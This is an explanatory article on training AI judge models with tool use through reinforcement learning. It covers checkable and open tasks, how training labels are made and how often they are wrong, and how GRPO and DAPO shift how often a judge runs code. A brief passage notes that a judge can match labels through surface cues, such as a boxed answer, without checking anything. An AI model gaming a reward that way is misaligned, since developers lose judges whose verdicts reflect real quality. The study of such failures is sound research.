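# Checkable and Open Tasks in Training AI Judges: How the Mix Affects When a Judge Uses Tools

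## What checkable and open tasks are, and what a judge does with them

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates the answers of other language models. It reads a user's request and one or more candidate answers, usually writes out its reasoning, and ends with a score or a choice. Developers use judges because human reviewers are slow and expensive, and because many requests have no answer key. Some recent judges can also write a short program while they reason, run it, and read the output before they decide. This helps when the request contains something to count or compute. Many other requests contain almost nothing a program can measure, and running one takes time and sometimes makes the judge less accurate.

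### Uses and formats

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes three uses of a judge. Its verdicts can serve as the reward for training another model, the *policy model*. After training, the judge can choose among the policy model's answers. For example, the policy model might answer the same question 16 times, and the judge picks the answer to show the user. In evaluation, the judge grades a benchmark in place of a human rater. Older *reward models* did similar work but output only a number. Here, "judge" also includes reward models that reason in text before giving the number.

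Judges come in three formats. A *pointwise* judge receives one response and gives it a score, for instance from 1 to 10. A *pairwise* judge, the most common format, receives two responses and picks the better one. A *listwise* judge receives three or more and returns the number of the best one.

Pairwise judges suffer from position bias, meaning that their verdict can change when the two responses swap places. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) counter this by showing the judge both orders during training and rewarding it only when it gets both right. A pointwise judge cannot have this bias because it sees only one response at a time, but it can produce a tie by giving two responses the same score. When there are many candidates, pointwise scoring also takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair. For 16 answers, it takes 16 judgments instead of 120. A knockout tournament,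 which Xu and colleagues use for selection, reduces the number of comparisons to 15.

### Two kinds of task

A *checkable task* is one whose answer a program can test against a known solution, a rule or a set of unit tests (small programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected output). For example, "What is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100?" is checkable because a program can compare the answer with 5050. An *open task*, such as a request for comfort after a death, has no such test, so the quality of an answer depends on what people, or models standing in for them, prefer. Researchers mostly call the two kinds of task "verifiable" and "non-verifiable".

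*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) adds a class between checkable and open tasks, called "ideally verifiable" tasks, in which the prompt determines the right answer only when combined with some further context. It also points out that a task can have exactly one right answer and still be intractable to compute, so a judge can't always check a checkable task with a short program.

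The distinction matters for training because of *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding its own attempts, and in this version a program assigns the rewards. For the sum above, the model writes eight complete attempts, each called a *rollout*. The program compares only the final number in each rollout with the stored solution, ignoring the reasoning, and returns 1 or 0. The training algorithm then makes the text of the successful attempts more probable and the text of the failed ones less probable. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the rewards are identical, so with the common algorithms the model learns nothing from that problem.

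Developers who train on human preferences have to estimate what people value from noisy comparisons. A program used as the grader gives a cleaner signal, but, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, successes may be rare and the reward usually captures only a narrow part of quality. Developers still need people or a judge for open tasks. A recent method is the *rubric*, a list of explicit criteria. The judge assesses each criterion separately, and the developer combines the results into one number, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes. Rubrics are also useful for checkable tasks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work in mathematics where they penalise spurious steps that a right-or-wrong reward would let through.

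Judging can be a checkable task even when the request being judged is open. Whitehouse and colleagues assembled 22,000 pairs of responses, 17,000 of them to prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations and 5,000 to mathematics problems. For each pair they stored a *label*, the recorded verdict on which response is better. The judge earned 1 when its verdict matched the label and 0 when it did not. A program can make that comparison whether the responses are poems or solutions to integrals, so a paper can accurately describe this as training a judge with verifiable rewards on non-verifiable tasks. Because the program compares only the verdict and the label, without evaluating the responses, a judge that matches a wrong label still earns 1.

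### Counting letters, and comforting someone

A *tool call* is a step in which a model runs code or a search and reads the result before going on. In TIR-Judge (short for tool-integrated reasoning), which Xu and colleagues built, the tool is a Python interpreter. The judge writes some reasoning, r₁, and then some code, c₁. The interpreter runs the code and returns an output, o₁. All three become part of the text the judge works from when it writes r₂. A judgment is a sequence r₁, c₁, o₁, r₂, c₂, o₂ and so on, ending in a verdict. The language model produces all of it by predicting text, except the outputs, which the interpreter computes exactly.

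Xu and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for a letter to a friend who recently moved away, written in English, entirely in capitals, with the letter "o" appearing at least 40 times. To compare two responses, A and B, TIR-Judge writes a few lines of Python that count the capital O's in each and check whether each response matches an upper-case copy of itself. A has 58 O's and B has 60, so both meet the minimum. Only A is entirely in capitals, so the judge picks A.

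Qwen3-8B, the base model for this version of TIR-Judge, judges the same pair by reading alone. It marks both responses as being in capitals, so it misses the one fault that separates them. It then counts the O's phrase by phrase and finds one in "MY DEAREST FRIEND", which has none. Its total for A is 23, although the terms it lists add up to 26, and its total for B is 20. It decides that both fail but prefers B for containing more O's, which contradicts its own totals. The developers picked this case as an illustration, so it shows a kind of error that a line of code removes, but not how often a text-only judge makes it.

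Even here, the code does not test whether the letter is in English or whether a friend would be glad to get it. Under TIR-Judge's instructions, the judge should assess correctness and disregard style and tone unless they affect whether the response follows the instruction, which largely excludes the second question.

Suppose a user writes that her brother died on Sunday and that she does not know what to do with herself. One reply lists the stages of grief and gives a helpline number. The other is three sentences long and asks what he was like. A program can count the words in each reply or confirm that the helpline number has the right number of digits. Neither check helps much in deciding which reply is better, and people may well disagree about that. *IFDECORATOR* (2025), a system for training models to follow instructions, divides the demands in a prompt the same way. "Exactly 100 words"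 is a *hard* constraint, which a script can check, and a demand for a certain emotional tone is a *soft* one, which takes human judgment.

### Three distinctions that "verifiable" blurs

The two examples are easy cases because three properties are all present in one and all absent in the other. In the capitals example, a program can check the answer, a program could have produced the label, and running a program helps the judge. None of this is true of the bereaved sister example. These properties don't always occur together, though much of the literature is written as if they did.

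Whether a program can check an answer depends on both the task and the information the checker has. Someone building a data set of mathematics problems has the solutions and only needs to compare answers with them. The judge in Xu and colleagues' setting never sees a reference answer, so it has to solve the problem itself or test the steps of the response. It may not be able to do this for a hard problem, even if the builder could check the answer easily.

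The source of a label is a fact about the data. Labels can come from unit tests, a person's stated preference, or other sources. For the chatbot prompts, Whitehouse and colleagues had a language model distort the original request and answer the distorted version, and they recorded that answer as the worse one. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, took their labels from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and trained smaller judges to agree with it. Neither method used a person or a test to compare the answers in a pair.

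Whether a tool helps depends on the judge as well as the task, because the tool has to improve on what the judge can do without it. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* They prompted models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation to use tools, without training them. On pairs of solutions to competition programming problems, code execution raised one strong judge's agreement with the correct label from 38% to 72%. On pairs of simple programming solutions, which are just as checkable, it lowered agreement by up to 9%. The judges already scored above 97% on the simple pairs without tools, and Findeis and colleagues suggest that the code pipeline mostly added noise. On hard school mathematics, the tool improved some judges and not others.

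The large gain from code execution on competition problems may have come partly from correcting a bias in the judges. Without tools, all of them did worse than chance on these problems, preferring the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time. The wrong programs came from GPT-4 and the right ones from the original data set, so the judges may have been favouring a familiar style.

An estimate of how much a tool helps applies only to the judge and prompt tested. When Findeis and colleagues gave a judge web search for long factual answers, agreement rose from 63% to 81% with a minimal prompt. With a more elaborate prompt, the same model reached 78% without search, and search added only two points.

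### Code quality and mixed instructions

Software is the standard example of a checkable field, and it shows the three distinctions most clearly. Tests check what a program does in the cases they cover. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) points out that code that passes may still contain needless complexity, duplicated logic or fragile assumptions. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 code changes written by AI systems released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without telling them who or what had written each change. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests. That figure is adjusted for their strictness, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes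 that these projects had in fact merged.

Some of the rejections were for bugs that the tests had missed, and others were for poor quality alone. If a judge were trained on such reviews, its labels would come from people even though coding is a checkable field. Running the code would help the judge with the first group of rejections and hardly at all with the second. Designers of judges handle this in different ways. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) uses a separate quality judge that has no tools and scores only clarity, design and fit with the rest of the project. Xu and colleagues split coding, putting competitive programming among their verifiable domains and "general coding" among the non-verifiable ones.

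Instructions often mix the two kinds of demand in one sentence. In *VerIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of checking whether responses follow such instructions: automatically written code, a language model reading the text, and a combination that sends each constraint to the method that suits it. They used a benchmark of response pairs. In some pairs the worse response broke only hard constraints (length, format, keywords), and in others only soft ones (style, content). QwQ-32B is a model trained to reason at length, and Qwen2.5-72B is a larger one that answers more directly.

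| Method | Hard constraint broken | Soft constraint broken | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| QwQ-32B only | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B only | 19.7% | 45.3% | 28.6% |
| Code and QwQ-32B | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Many of these figures are below the 50% expected from a coin toss, presumably because a method gets no credit for a pair if it passes or fails both responses. Still, code roughly doubles the accuracy of the better reader on countable demands, but it is nearly useless on style. Peng and colleagues found the models weakest on length and keywords, and suggest this is because models have trouble with counting in general.

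In that benchmark the better response is the one that follows the instruction more closely. Preference labels don't always work this way. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, examined an existing benchmark of preferred and less preferred responses and decided not to use it, because a preferred response may still break the instruction while the less preferred one satisfies it in full. Suppose someone asks for a warm condolence note of under 80 words, and a reader prefers the warmer of two notes although it has 95 words and the other is within the limit. A judge that counts the words correctly and picks the shorter note receives a reward of 0. Training on this example would discourage the judge from counting, even though the task has a checkable part and the count was correct.

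Xu and colleagues trained TIR-Judge on both checkable and open tasks, hoping it would learn when running code is worthwhile and when reasoning is enough. The reward depends on a stored label and any terms the designers added about tool use, and the judge receives it on a particular mixture of prompts. It does not directly specify when to run code. What makes a judge trained on both kinds of task call a tool on one prompt and not on another?

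## Where the training labels come from

A judge in training gets a reward when its verdict matches a stored label. The way those labels were made therefore affects both what the judge learns to look for and how useful it is to run code.

When a judge is rewarded for matching a label, a program can compute the reward even for an open task. But the difficulty moves to an earlier stage, when a person, a program or another model has to decide the label.

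### One format for both kinds of prompt

In the version of J1 published in 2026, Whitehouse and colleagues describe their core contribution as this conversion of both kinds of prompt into "a unified format with verifiable rewards." During training, the judge writes five judgments of each pair.

Labels on pairs can also train a pointwise judge, so the training data doesn't need a score for each response. The judge scores the two responses separately from 0 to 10 and receives a reward of 1 if the response with the better label gets the higher score. On pairs drawn from checkable benchmarks, the pointwise judge with 8 billion parameters ranked the responses correctly 53.8% of the time. The best pairwise judge of that size gave the right verdict with the responses in both orders on 43.9% of pairs.

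Whitehouse and colleagues took their pairs from EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained by a different method in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025). For mathematics, a Mixtral model wrote several solutions to each problem. Solutions with the correct final answer became the better responses, and those with a wrong answer became the worse ones. For the chatbot prompts, the better response answers the original request and the worse one answers a distorted version of it. If the user wants a packing list for Iceland in January, the distorted request might ask for July. Even a good list for July would be a poor answer to the original request. The label is right as long as the distortion matters and the answer to the original request is not worse for some other reason.

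About four in five of the pairs come from open prompts. Saha and colleagues count 17,588 pairs from chatbot conversations and 4,141 from mathematics, so the number of mathematics pairs is closer to 4,000 than to the 5,000 that Whitehouse and colleagues give.

In the July 2025 text of J1, every variant trains on the full set of pairs. Whitehouse and colleagues vary the reward, the prompt and the format but not the mixture, so they have no judge trained on only one kind of task. Their benchmark results give an indirect hint about the mixture's effect. The 70-billion-parameter judge improved on its starting model from 65.7% to 72.9% on pairs with a checkable answer and from 52.2% to 69.3% on a small benchmark of instructions with several constraints, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on pairs labelled by human preference. That last gain is small for a judge trained mostly on open prompts. One explanation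 is that the chatbot labels mark which response answered the request as written, rather than which response people liked. The 8-billion-parameter judge fits this explanation less well, since it gained about four points on both human preferences and checkable answers.

### Making a checkable pair

Xu and colleagues made some of TIR-Judge's training pairs by sampling answers from several models, testing them automatically, and pairing passes with failures. To illustrate, one problem in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, is to find the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure when each independently has it with probability 1/5. The stored solution is 448/15625.

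The builder first collects answers from several models. Suppose they are 448/15625, 64/78125 and 0.028672. The second is wrong because it gives the chance for one particular set of four islands, and there are 35 such sets. A program extracts each final answer and compares it with the stored solution. The builder then pairs an answer that passed with one that failed and records the passing answer as better.

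The answers 448/15625 and 64/78125 make a sound training pair because their values differ. The decimal 0.028672 equals 448/15625 exactly, but a checker that compares the two as text will reject it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports this case, in which a model gave the decimal and a rule-based checker marked it wrong. Pairing the fraction with the decimal would train the judge to prefer one way of writing a number over another.

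For instructions, the test is a function that counts words or looks for a required phrase, and for programs it is a set of unit tests. The procedure yields no pair when all the sampled answers pass or all fail, so the easiest and hardest problems tend to drop out.

The source of the two answers in a pair also matters. If the passing answers share a visible feature that the failing ones lack, a judge can match the labels without checking anything. For example, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that in the mathematics pairs of RewardBench, a widely used test of judges, the correct responses put the answer in a box, while the incorrect ones put it after the heading "# Answer". Drawing passing and failing answers from the same group of models makes such a difference less likely.

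Builders can also create a stored answer where none existed. In *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) hide a phrase in a medical or security text and ask a model to pick it from a list. However, they train models to answer questions, not to act as judges.

### Making an open pair

In HelpSteer3-Preference, a public NVIDIA data set of 40,476 pairs, people supply the labels. The prompts come from real chatbot conversations. Two different models each respond to a prompt, and three to five annotators independently compare the responses. They use a six-point scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), with no zero, or declare that neither response is valid. They also write a sentence or two of justification. They may search the internet to check facts but may not consult a language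 model.

Wang and colleagues then turn these opinions into one label. They discard a pair if any annotator called both responses invalid. Otherwise they keep the three scores closest together. If those three differ by more than two points, they discard the pair; if not, they round the average of the three to a whole number. Suppose five annotators compare two condolence notes and answer −2, −2, −1, 1 and 3. The three closest scores are −2, −2 and −1, which average −1.67, so the label becomes −2, meaning response 1 is better. The label does not record that two of the five annotators preferred response 2.

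If the three scores are −1, 1 and 1, the average is 0.33 and the label is 0, a tie. Wang and colleagues publish the ties but leave them out when training reward models. A developer could also drop every pair with a label of 1 or −1. This gives cleaner labels but removes pairs of responses that are close in quality, which a judge will often have to compare in use.

The recorded strength of a preference may also depend on the annotators. One company supplied them for the English data, where the most common labels are 2 and −2, and another supplied them for the other languages, where the labels cluster around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators to be more or less decisive, or that the prompts in other languages were easier and the responses more alike.

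### How often the labels are wrong

Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890 for the human labels, which is usually considered very high. Kappa is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. However, the team calculated kappa after removing the outlying scores and the pairs with large disagreements, and they give this filtering as one reason for the high figure. Keeping only the three closest scores out of five would raise agreement even among people who were guessing. The figure therefore measures how consistent the remaining labels are, not how often a new annotator would agree with them.

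For checkable tasks, researchers can count errors directly. When a checker makes an error, it marks a correct answer as the loser of a training pair or a wrong answer as the winner. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of such errors in *Checking the Checkers*. They found that programs comparing final answers err mostly by rejecting correct ones, while unit tests err mostly by accepting wrong programs. Language models used as checkers tend to err by accepting wrong answers, with some exceptions.

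*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* reports the errors two checkers made on one small model's answers to 500 MATH problems. The rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones. The other checker, a language model, rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 incorrect ones.

The largest count of wrong rejections comes from *TinyV*, by Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind TIR-Judge. They had a model answer a large set of mathematics problems four times each and collected the 226,000 responses that a common rule-based checker had marked wrong. Two language models then reviewed these responses, and the researchers counted the 87,000 (38.5%) that both models called correct as wrong rejections. A manual check of 200 of those found one mistake. The wrong rejections were usually caused by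 ordinary words in an answer or by differences in formatting or notation.

The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, and the share of all responses would be smaller. But a builder looks for losing answers among the rejected responses, and drawing them at random from this pool would put two correct answers in more than a third of the pairs.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured wrong rejections without human review. She rewrote 4,990 stored answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any checker that rejects a rewrite has made an error. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. The two lowest rates came from two settings of the same software, and in one of those settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Models don't produce all of these rewrites equally often, so the percentages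 are useful for comparing checkers but not for predicting error rates in real data.

She also found that one checker systematically accepts wrong answers. It allows a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so it accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000. It accepted every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. A judge trained on this checker's labels could count correctly and still lose the reward, but only on problems with large answers.

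For code, Gupta and Joshi report a study of MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks. MBPP's original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer set of tests rejected, although on inspection only about half of those accepted programs were wrong. Stored solutions can also be faulty, as 11% were in HumanEval, another set of programming tasks.

A developer can try to recover correct answers that a rule-based checker rejected by having a language model check the rejected answers again. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) recommends combining the two methods in this way when rules alone miss too many correct answers. It also finds that rule-based checkers reject more correct answers as the models they grade get stronger. Training pairs made with an older checker and newer models may therefore have less accurate labels than expected from the checker's earlier accuracy figures.

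All these studies looked at checkers for models that solve problems. They show how large the error in a judge's labels could be, but none of them measured it in a judge's training set. How much such errors slow or distort learning depends partly on whether they are random.

### Two meanings of "better"

An error-free label records only part of what makes a response good. A program that compares final answers gives a rambling solution the same mark as an elegant one. It also gives a sound derivation the same mark as one that reached the right number through two mistakes that cancelled out. Gupta and Joshi note that whether the second case counts as an error depends on what the designer meant to reward.

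Preference labels capture more qualities of a response, some of which have little to do with the request. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the English part of their data and another on the rest. Both were the older kind that outputs only a number. The team tested both on RM-Bench, a benchmark of chat, safety, mathematics and coding prompts, each with right and wrong responses in short and long versions. The table shows how often each model scored a short, correct response above a wrong one.

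| Wrong response | English labels | Labels in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Long | 59.8% | 78.3% |
| Long, with headings and lists | 54.9% | 76.7% |

The two models are equally good at picking the correct response when both responses are short. Making the wrong response longer lowers the English model's accuracy by 25 points and the other model's by six. The bias toward longer responses therefore varies between sets of human labels, but the cause is uncertain because these two sets differ in their annotators, prompts and languages. Reasoning in text before scoring does not remove the bias. Wang and colleagues also trained reward models that reason first, and the English one scored 90.5% when the correct response had the advantage in length and formatting but 72.1% when the wrong one did.

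For their coding pairs, Wang and colleagues asked annotators to consider whether code had enough comments and followed a recognised style, as well as whether it worked. A reward model trained only on these pairs did poorly on coding benchmarks in which correctness alone decides the label, scoring 65.5% on RM-Bench and 54.8% on JudgeBench. A model trained only on science and mathematics pairs did better on both, with 68.5% and 66.7%. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs across four subjects, so its coding figures are rough. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark labels and the annotators' labels reflect different standards, which would mean that the model had learned its labels well but was tested on something else.

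A judge trained on both kinds of label has to learn both standards, and the labels don't show which standard produced them. Suppose a student asks for a solution to the islands problem that she can follow. One reply reaches the correct answer, 448/15625, in two cramped lines. The other explains each step but forgets to multiply by the 35 sets and ends at 64/78125. A program would label the first reply as better. Annotators might disagree, and some would choose the second without noticing the mistake.

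If the training data contains many pairs like this, with labels from both sources, the reward favours whichever standard is more common. Suppose 70% of the labels favour the correct reply and 30% the clear one. A judge that always picks the correct reply earns 0.7 on average, while one that picks it 70% of the time, matching the labels, earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The reward therefore pushes the judge to pick the correct reply every time. If the mixture changed so that fewer than half the labels favoured the correct reply, the reward would push the judge to pick the clear one every time instead.

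The judge can earn more than 0.7 if something in the prompt reveals where the label came from. If program-made labels are mostly for competition problems and human labels are mostly for chat, the judge does best by applying a different standard to each. Running code helps it predict the label when a program made that label by testing the answer. It helps much less when the label came from annotators who also considered comments and style, even if both requests are about code.

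## How reinforcement learning makes tool calls more or less frequent

Rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts can still change how often it runs code, because training makes every part of a successful rollout more probable, including the decision to write a program. The judge learns to run code more often if rollouts with code succeed more often than rollouts without it, and less often if they succeed less often.

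### One step of training

A widely used algorithm for this kind of training is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Suppose a judge is training on the two letters to a friend, where only letter A is entirely in capitals and the label is A. One step goes as follows:

1. The judge writes a group of rollouts for the same prompt, here eight. Four of them run code and four only read the letters.
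2. A program compares each verdict with the label and returns 1 or 0. Three of the four rollouts with code pick A, while the other counts only the O's and picks B. Two of the four rollouts without code pick A.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, which is 5/8 or 0.625. Each correct rollout now has +0.375 and each wrong one −0.625.
4. It divides these numbers by the standard deviation of the eight rewards, a measure of their spread, which is 0.48 here. The results, +0.77 and −1.29, are the rollouts' *advantages*.
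5. It adjusts the model so that the text of rollouts with a positive advantage becomes more probable and the text of those with a negative advantage less probable.

Step 4 scales all eight numbers equally, so the effect on tool calls is already visible after step 3. The rollouts with code average +0.125 and those without it average −0.125. The gap of 0.25 is the difference between their success rates, 75% and 50%. The update makes the judge more likely to start a program on this prompt, and probably on similar ones. But a single group is weak evidence, since the gap would have been zero if one more rollout with code had picked B.

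An advantage applies to the whole text of a rollout, so a tool call also gets credit for good reasoning elsewhere in it. In *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) train models to answer questions about images using tools such as a text reader. They warn that training may reinforce calls simply because they occur alongside successful reasoning. This accidental credit averages out over many rollouts that share the same reasoning up to the decision to call, but a group of eight rollouts is small for that.

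### The gain from the tool

Let q be the probability that the judge calls the tool on a given kind of prompt. When the only reward is for a correct verdict, its expected reward is

q × P(correct given a call) + (1 − q) × P(correct given no call).

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, write the expected reward of a model with several tools as the same kind of sum. If q rises by one percentage point, the expected reward changes by one hundredth of

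g = P(correct given a call) − P(correct given no call).

This difference, g, is the *gain from the tool*. Cui and colleagues give the same expression for the advantage of calling over not calling at a given point in the reasoning. Training raises the call rate when g is positive and lowers it when g is negative.

Training changes q indirectly, by adjusting the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. If a single score controls the decision to call, its average update is proportional to q(1 − q) × g. The factor q(1 − q) is 0.25 when the judge calls the tool half the time, 0.09 when it calls 10% of the time, and about 0.01 when it calls 1% of the time. It shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1 because the algorithm compares rollouts that include a call with rollouts that don't, and one of the two kinds becomes rare.

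g does not include the time or compute a call uses. If a call takes a minute and never changes the verdict, g is zero, and the reward does not train the judge to stop making it. When the reward also has terms for format or tool use, as TIR-Judge's does, g is the difference in expected total reward.

### A judge that cannot tell the tasks apart

Suppose running code raises a judge's accuracy by 20 percentage points on checkable tasks (g_c = 0.20) and lowers it by 5 points on open ones (g_o = −0.05). These numbers are made up for illustration, but Findeis and colleagues found both gains and losses in accuracy when they prompted judges to use tools.

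If the judge cannot tell the two kinds of task apart, it has one call rate for both. With a share s of checkable prompts in the training data, the average gain is s × g_c + (1 − s) × g_o. Calls spread when this is positive, which happens when

s > −g_o / (g_c − g_o) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 20%.

| Checkable share | Average gain from the tool | Call rate on both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.025 | falls |
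| 20% | 0 | stays the same |
| 50% | +0.075 | rises |
| 80% | +0.150 | rises |

When half the training tasks are checkable, this judge ends up running code on nearly everything, including replies to a bereaved sister. This makes it 7.5 points more accurate on average than if it never ran code, but running code only on checkable tasks would make it 10 points more accurate. When 10% of the tasks are checkable, the judge stops running code altogether, even for counting letters.

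Tool calls become more frequent when the share of checkable tasks is above a threshold, which depends on how much code helps on checkable tasks relative to how much it hurts on open ones. The threshold would be 50% if the help and harm were equal, and zero if code did no harm on open tasks.

The calculation assumes that every prompt of one kind has the same gain and that the gains stay fixed during training. In practice, the gain from calls rises as a judge learns to write better code and falls as it learns to count reliably by reading. The calculation also leaves out step 4, the division by the spread.

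### A judge that can tell them apart

A judge that recognises the two kinds of task can learn a separate call rate for each. The update to its call rate is proportional to s × g_c on checkable tasks and to (1 − s) × g_o on open ones. Changing s, the share of checkable tasks, changes the size of these updates but not their direction. If g_c is positive and g_o is negative, as before, calls become more frequent on checkable tasks and less frequent on open ones in any mixture that contains both.

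The mixture still matters because training runs end. The next table shows a judge that starts with a call rate of 50% on both kinds of task and stops training when its rate on checkable tasks reaches 90%. The table uses the same simplifications as before and ignores random variation between groups.

| Checkable share | Final call rate, checkable | Final call rate, open | Training time (80% share = 1) |
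|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 10% | 4.0 |
| 50% | 90% | 31% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 90% | 45% | 1.0 |

With 80% checkable tasks, the judge quickly learns to run code where it helps, but by the end of training it has barely begun to stop running code where it hurts. This is because it trained on too few open prompts, though the final call rates alone could suggest that it can't distinguish the two kinds of task.

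Small gains are also harder to learn reliably. If the judge's accuracy is around 70%, it takes about 42 rollouts with a tool call and 42 without to distinguish a 20-point difference in accuracy from chance (at two standard errors). A 5-point difference takes about 670 of each. If the data contains few open prompts, random variation may move the call rate on open tasks in the wrong direction for a long time.

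Yang and colleagues report that a model learned to use a tool on one type of task without using it much more on another. They used GRPO to train it on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, with access to web search and a Python interpreter. Its accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from 25.4% to 55.2%, which they attribute to learning to search. The share of mathematics problems on which it searched rose only from 0.4% to 2.4%. However, the model was answering questions rather than judging answers, and factual questions look very different from mathematics problems. Two requests about code whose labels came from different sources would be much harder to tell apart.

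### What wrong labels do to the gain

A wrong label reverses a pairwise judge's reward, so a call that makes the right verdict more likely by g lowers the expected reward by g on that prompt. When a random fraction e of the labels is wrong, the average gain is

(1 − e) × g − e × g = (1 − 2e) × g.

With 10% of labels wrong, a gain of 0.20 shrinks to 0.16. With 25% wrong it halves, and with 50% wrong it disappears.

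If both kinds of task have the same label error rate, the threshold stays at 20% because the factor cancels out. If instead 5% of labels are wrong on checkable tasks and 25% on open tasks, the gains become 0.18 and −0.025, and the threshold falls to 12%. Noisier labels on open tasks weaken the signal against unhelpful calls there, so those calls spread more easily.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a more general factor, which is 1 minus the sum of two error rates, the rate at which the checker rejects correct answers and the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. They tested it by training a small model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy rose when the factor was positive and fell when it was negative. They conclude that noise mostly slows learning as long as the factor is above zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards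 under Imperfect Verifiers* uses the same factor to correct the rewards. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, the factor is 0.7, so the correction subtracts 0.1 from each reward and divides the result by 0.7. With this correction, results on mathematics were close to those from training with clean rewards.

Wrong labels in a judge's training set do more harm than this theory suggests. Rad and colleagues assume that errors occur independently in each rollout, so a larger group averages them out. But a wrong stored label affects all eight rollouts in the same way, so generating more rollouts does not help. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also disputes the optimistic view, arguing that an earlier result showing robustness to noise came from a supposedly noisy data set that contained many correct annotations.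 On truly noisy data, more advanced training methods did no better than plain GRPO.

The factor 1 − 2e also assumes that errors are unrelated to whether the tool helps. Suppose running code raises accuracy by 0.60 on a third of the checkable prompts and makes no difference on the rest, for an average gain of 0.20. If 20% of all labels are wrong at random, the average gain falls to 0.12. If the same number of errors all fall on the prompts where code helps, 60% of the labels there are wrong. The gain on those prompts becomes (1 − 1.2) × 0.60 = −0.12, and the average over all checkable prompts is −0.04. Training would then discourage running code even though 80% of the labels are right. This could happen if annotators often preferred the warmer condolence note to the one that respected the word limit.

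### Groups that teach nothing

The model learns nothing from a group with eight equal rewards, because subtracting the mean leaves only zeros. *DAPO* (2025), an extension of GRPO developed by ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, then samples more prompts until the batch is full. Xu and colleagues trained TIR-Judge with DAPO, including this filter.

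If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, a group of eight is unanimous with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the formula for groups of any size. For a task at 95% accuracy, 66% of groups are unanimous, so the filter keeps about 34%. For a task at 70% accuracy, it keeps about 94%. A data set split evenly between these two kinds of task therefore has a *nominal mixture* of 50:50, but the *effective mixture*, the one in the batches that contribute to updates, is about 26:74.

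The 26% does not belong in the threshold formula, because the gain from the tool is already averaged over all groups, including unanimous ones, which contribute zero. Discarding unanimous groups and refilling the batch enlarges the updates from both kinds of task by the same factor, on average, so the balance between them stays the same. The effective mixture does show how many useful comparisons each kind of task supplies, and it gives early warning when the judge has almost stopped learning from one kind.

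Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes unanimous groups more common. Suppose the 70% accuracy is an average over two equal sets of prompts, one that the judge always gets right and one that it gets right 40% of the time. The filter then keeps about 49% of the groups instead of 94%. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous on 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates.

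Hard tasks drop out too. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), which also uses groups of eight, easy prompts contributed to an average of 5.26 updates per training run and the hardest prompts to 2.14. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises DAPO's filter for concentrating training on problems of medium difficulty, and instead samples more rollouts for hard prompts.

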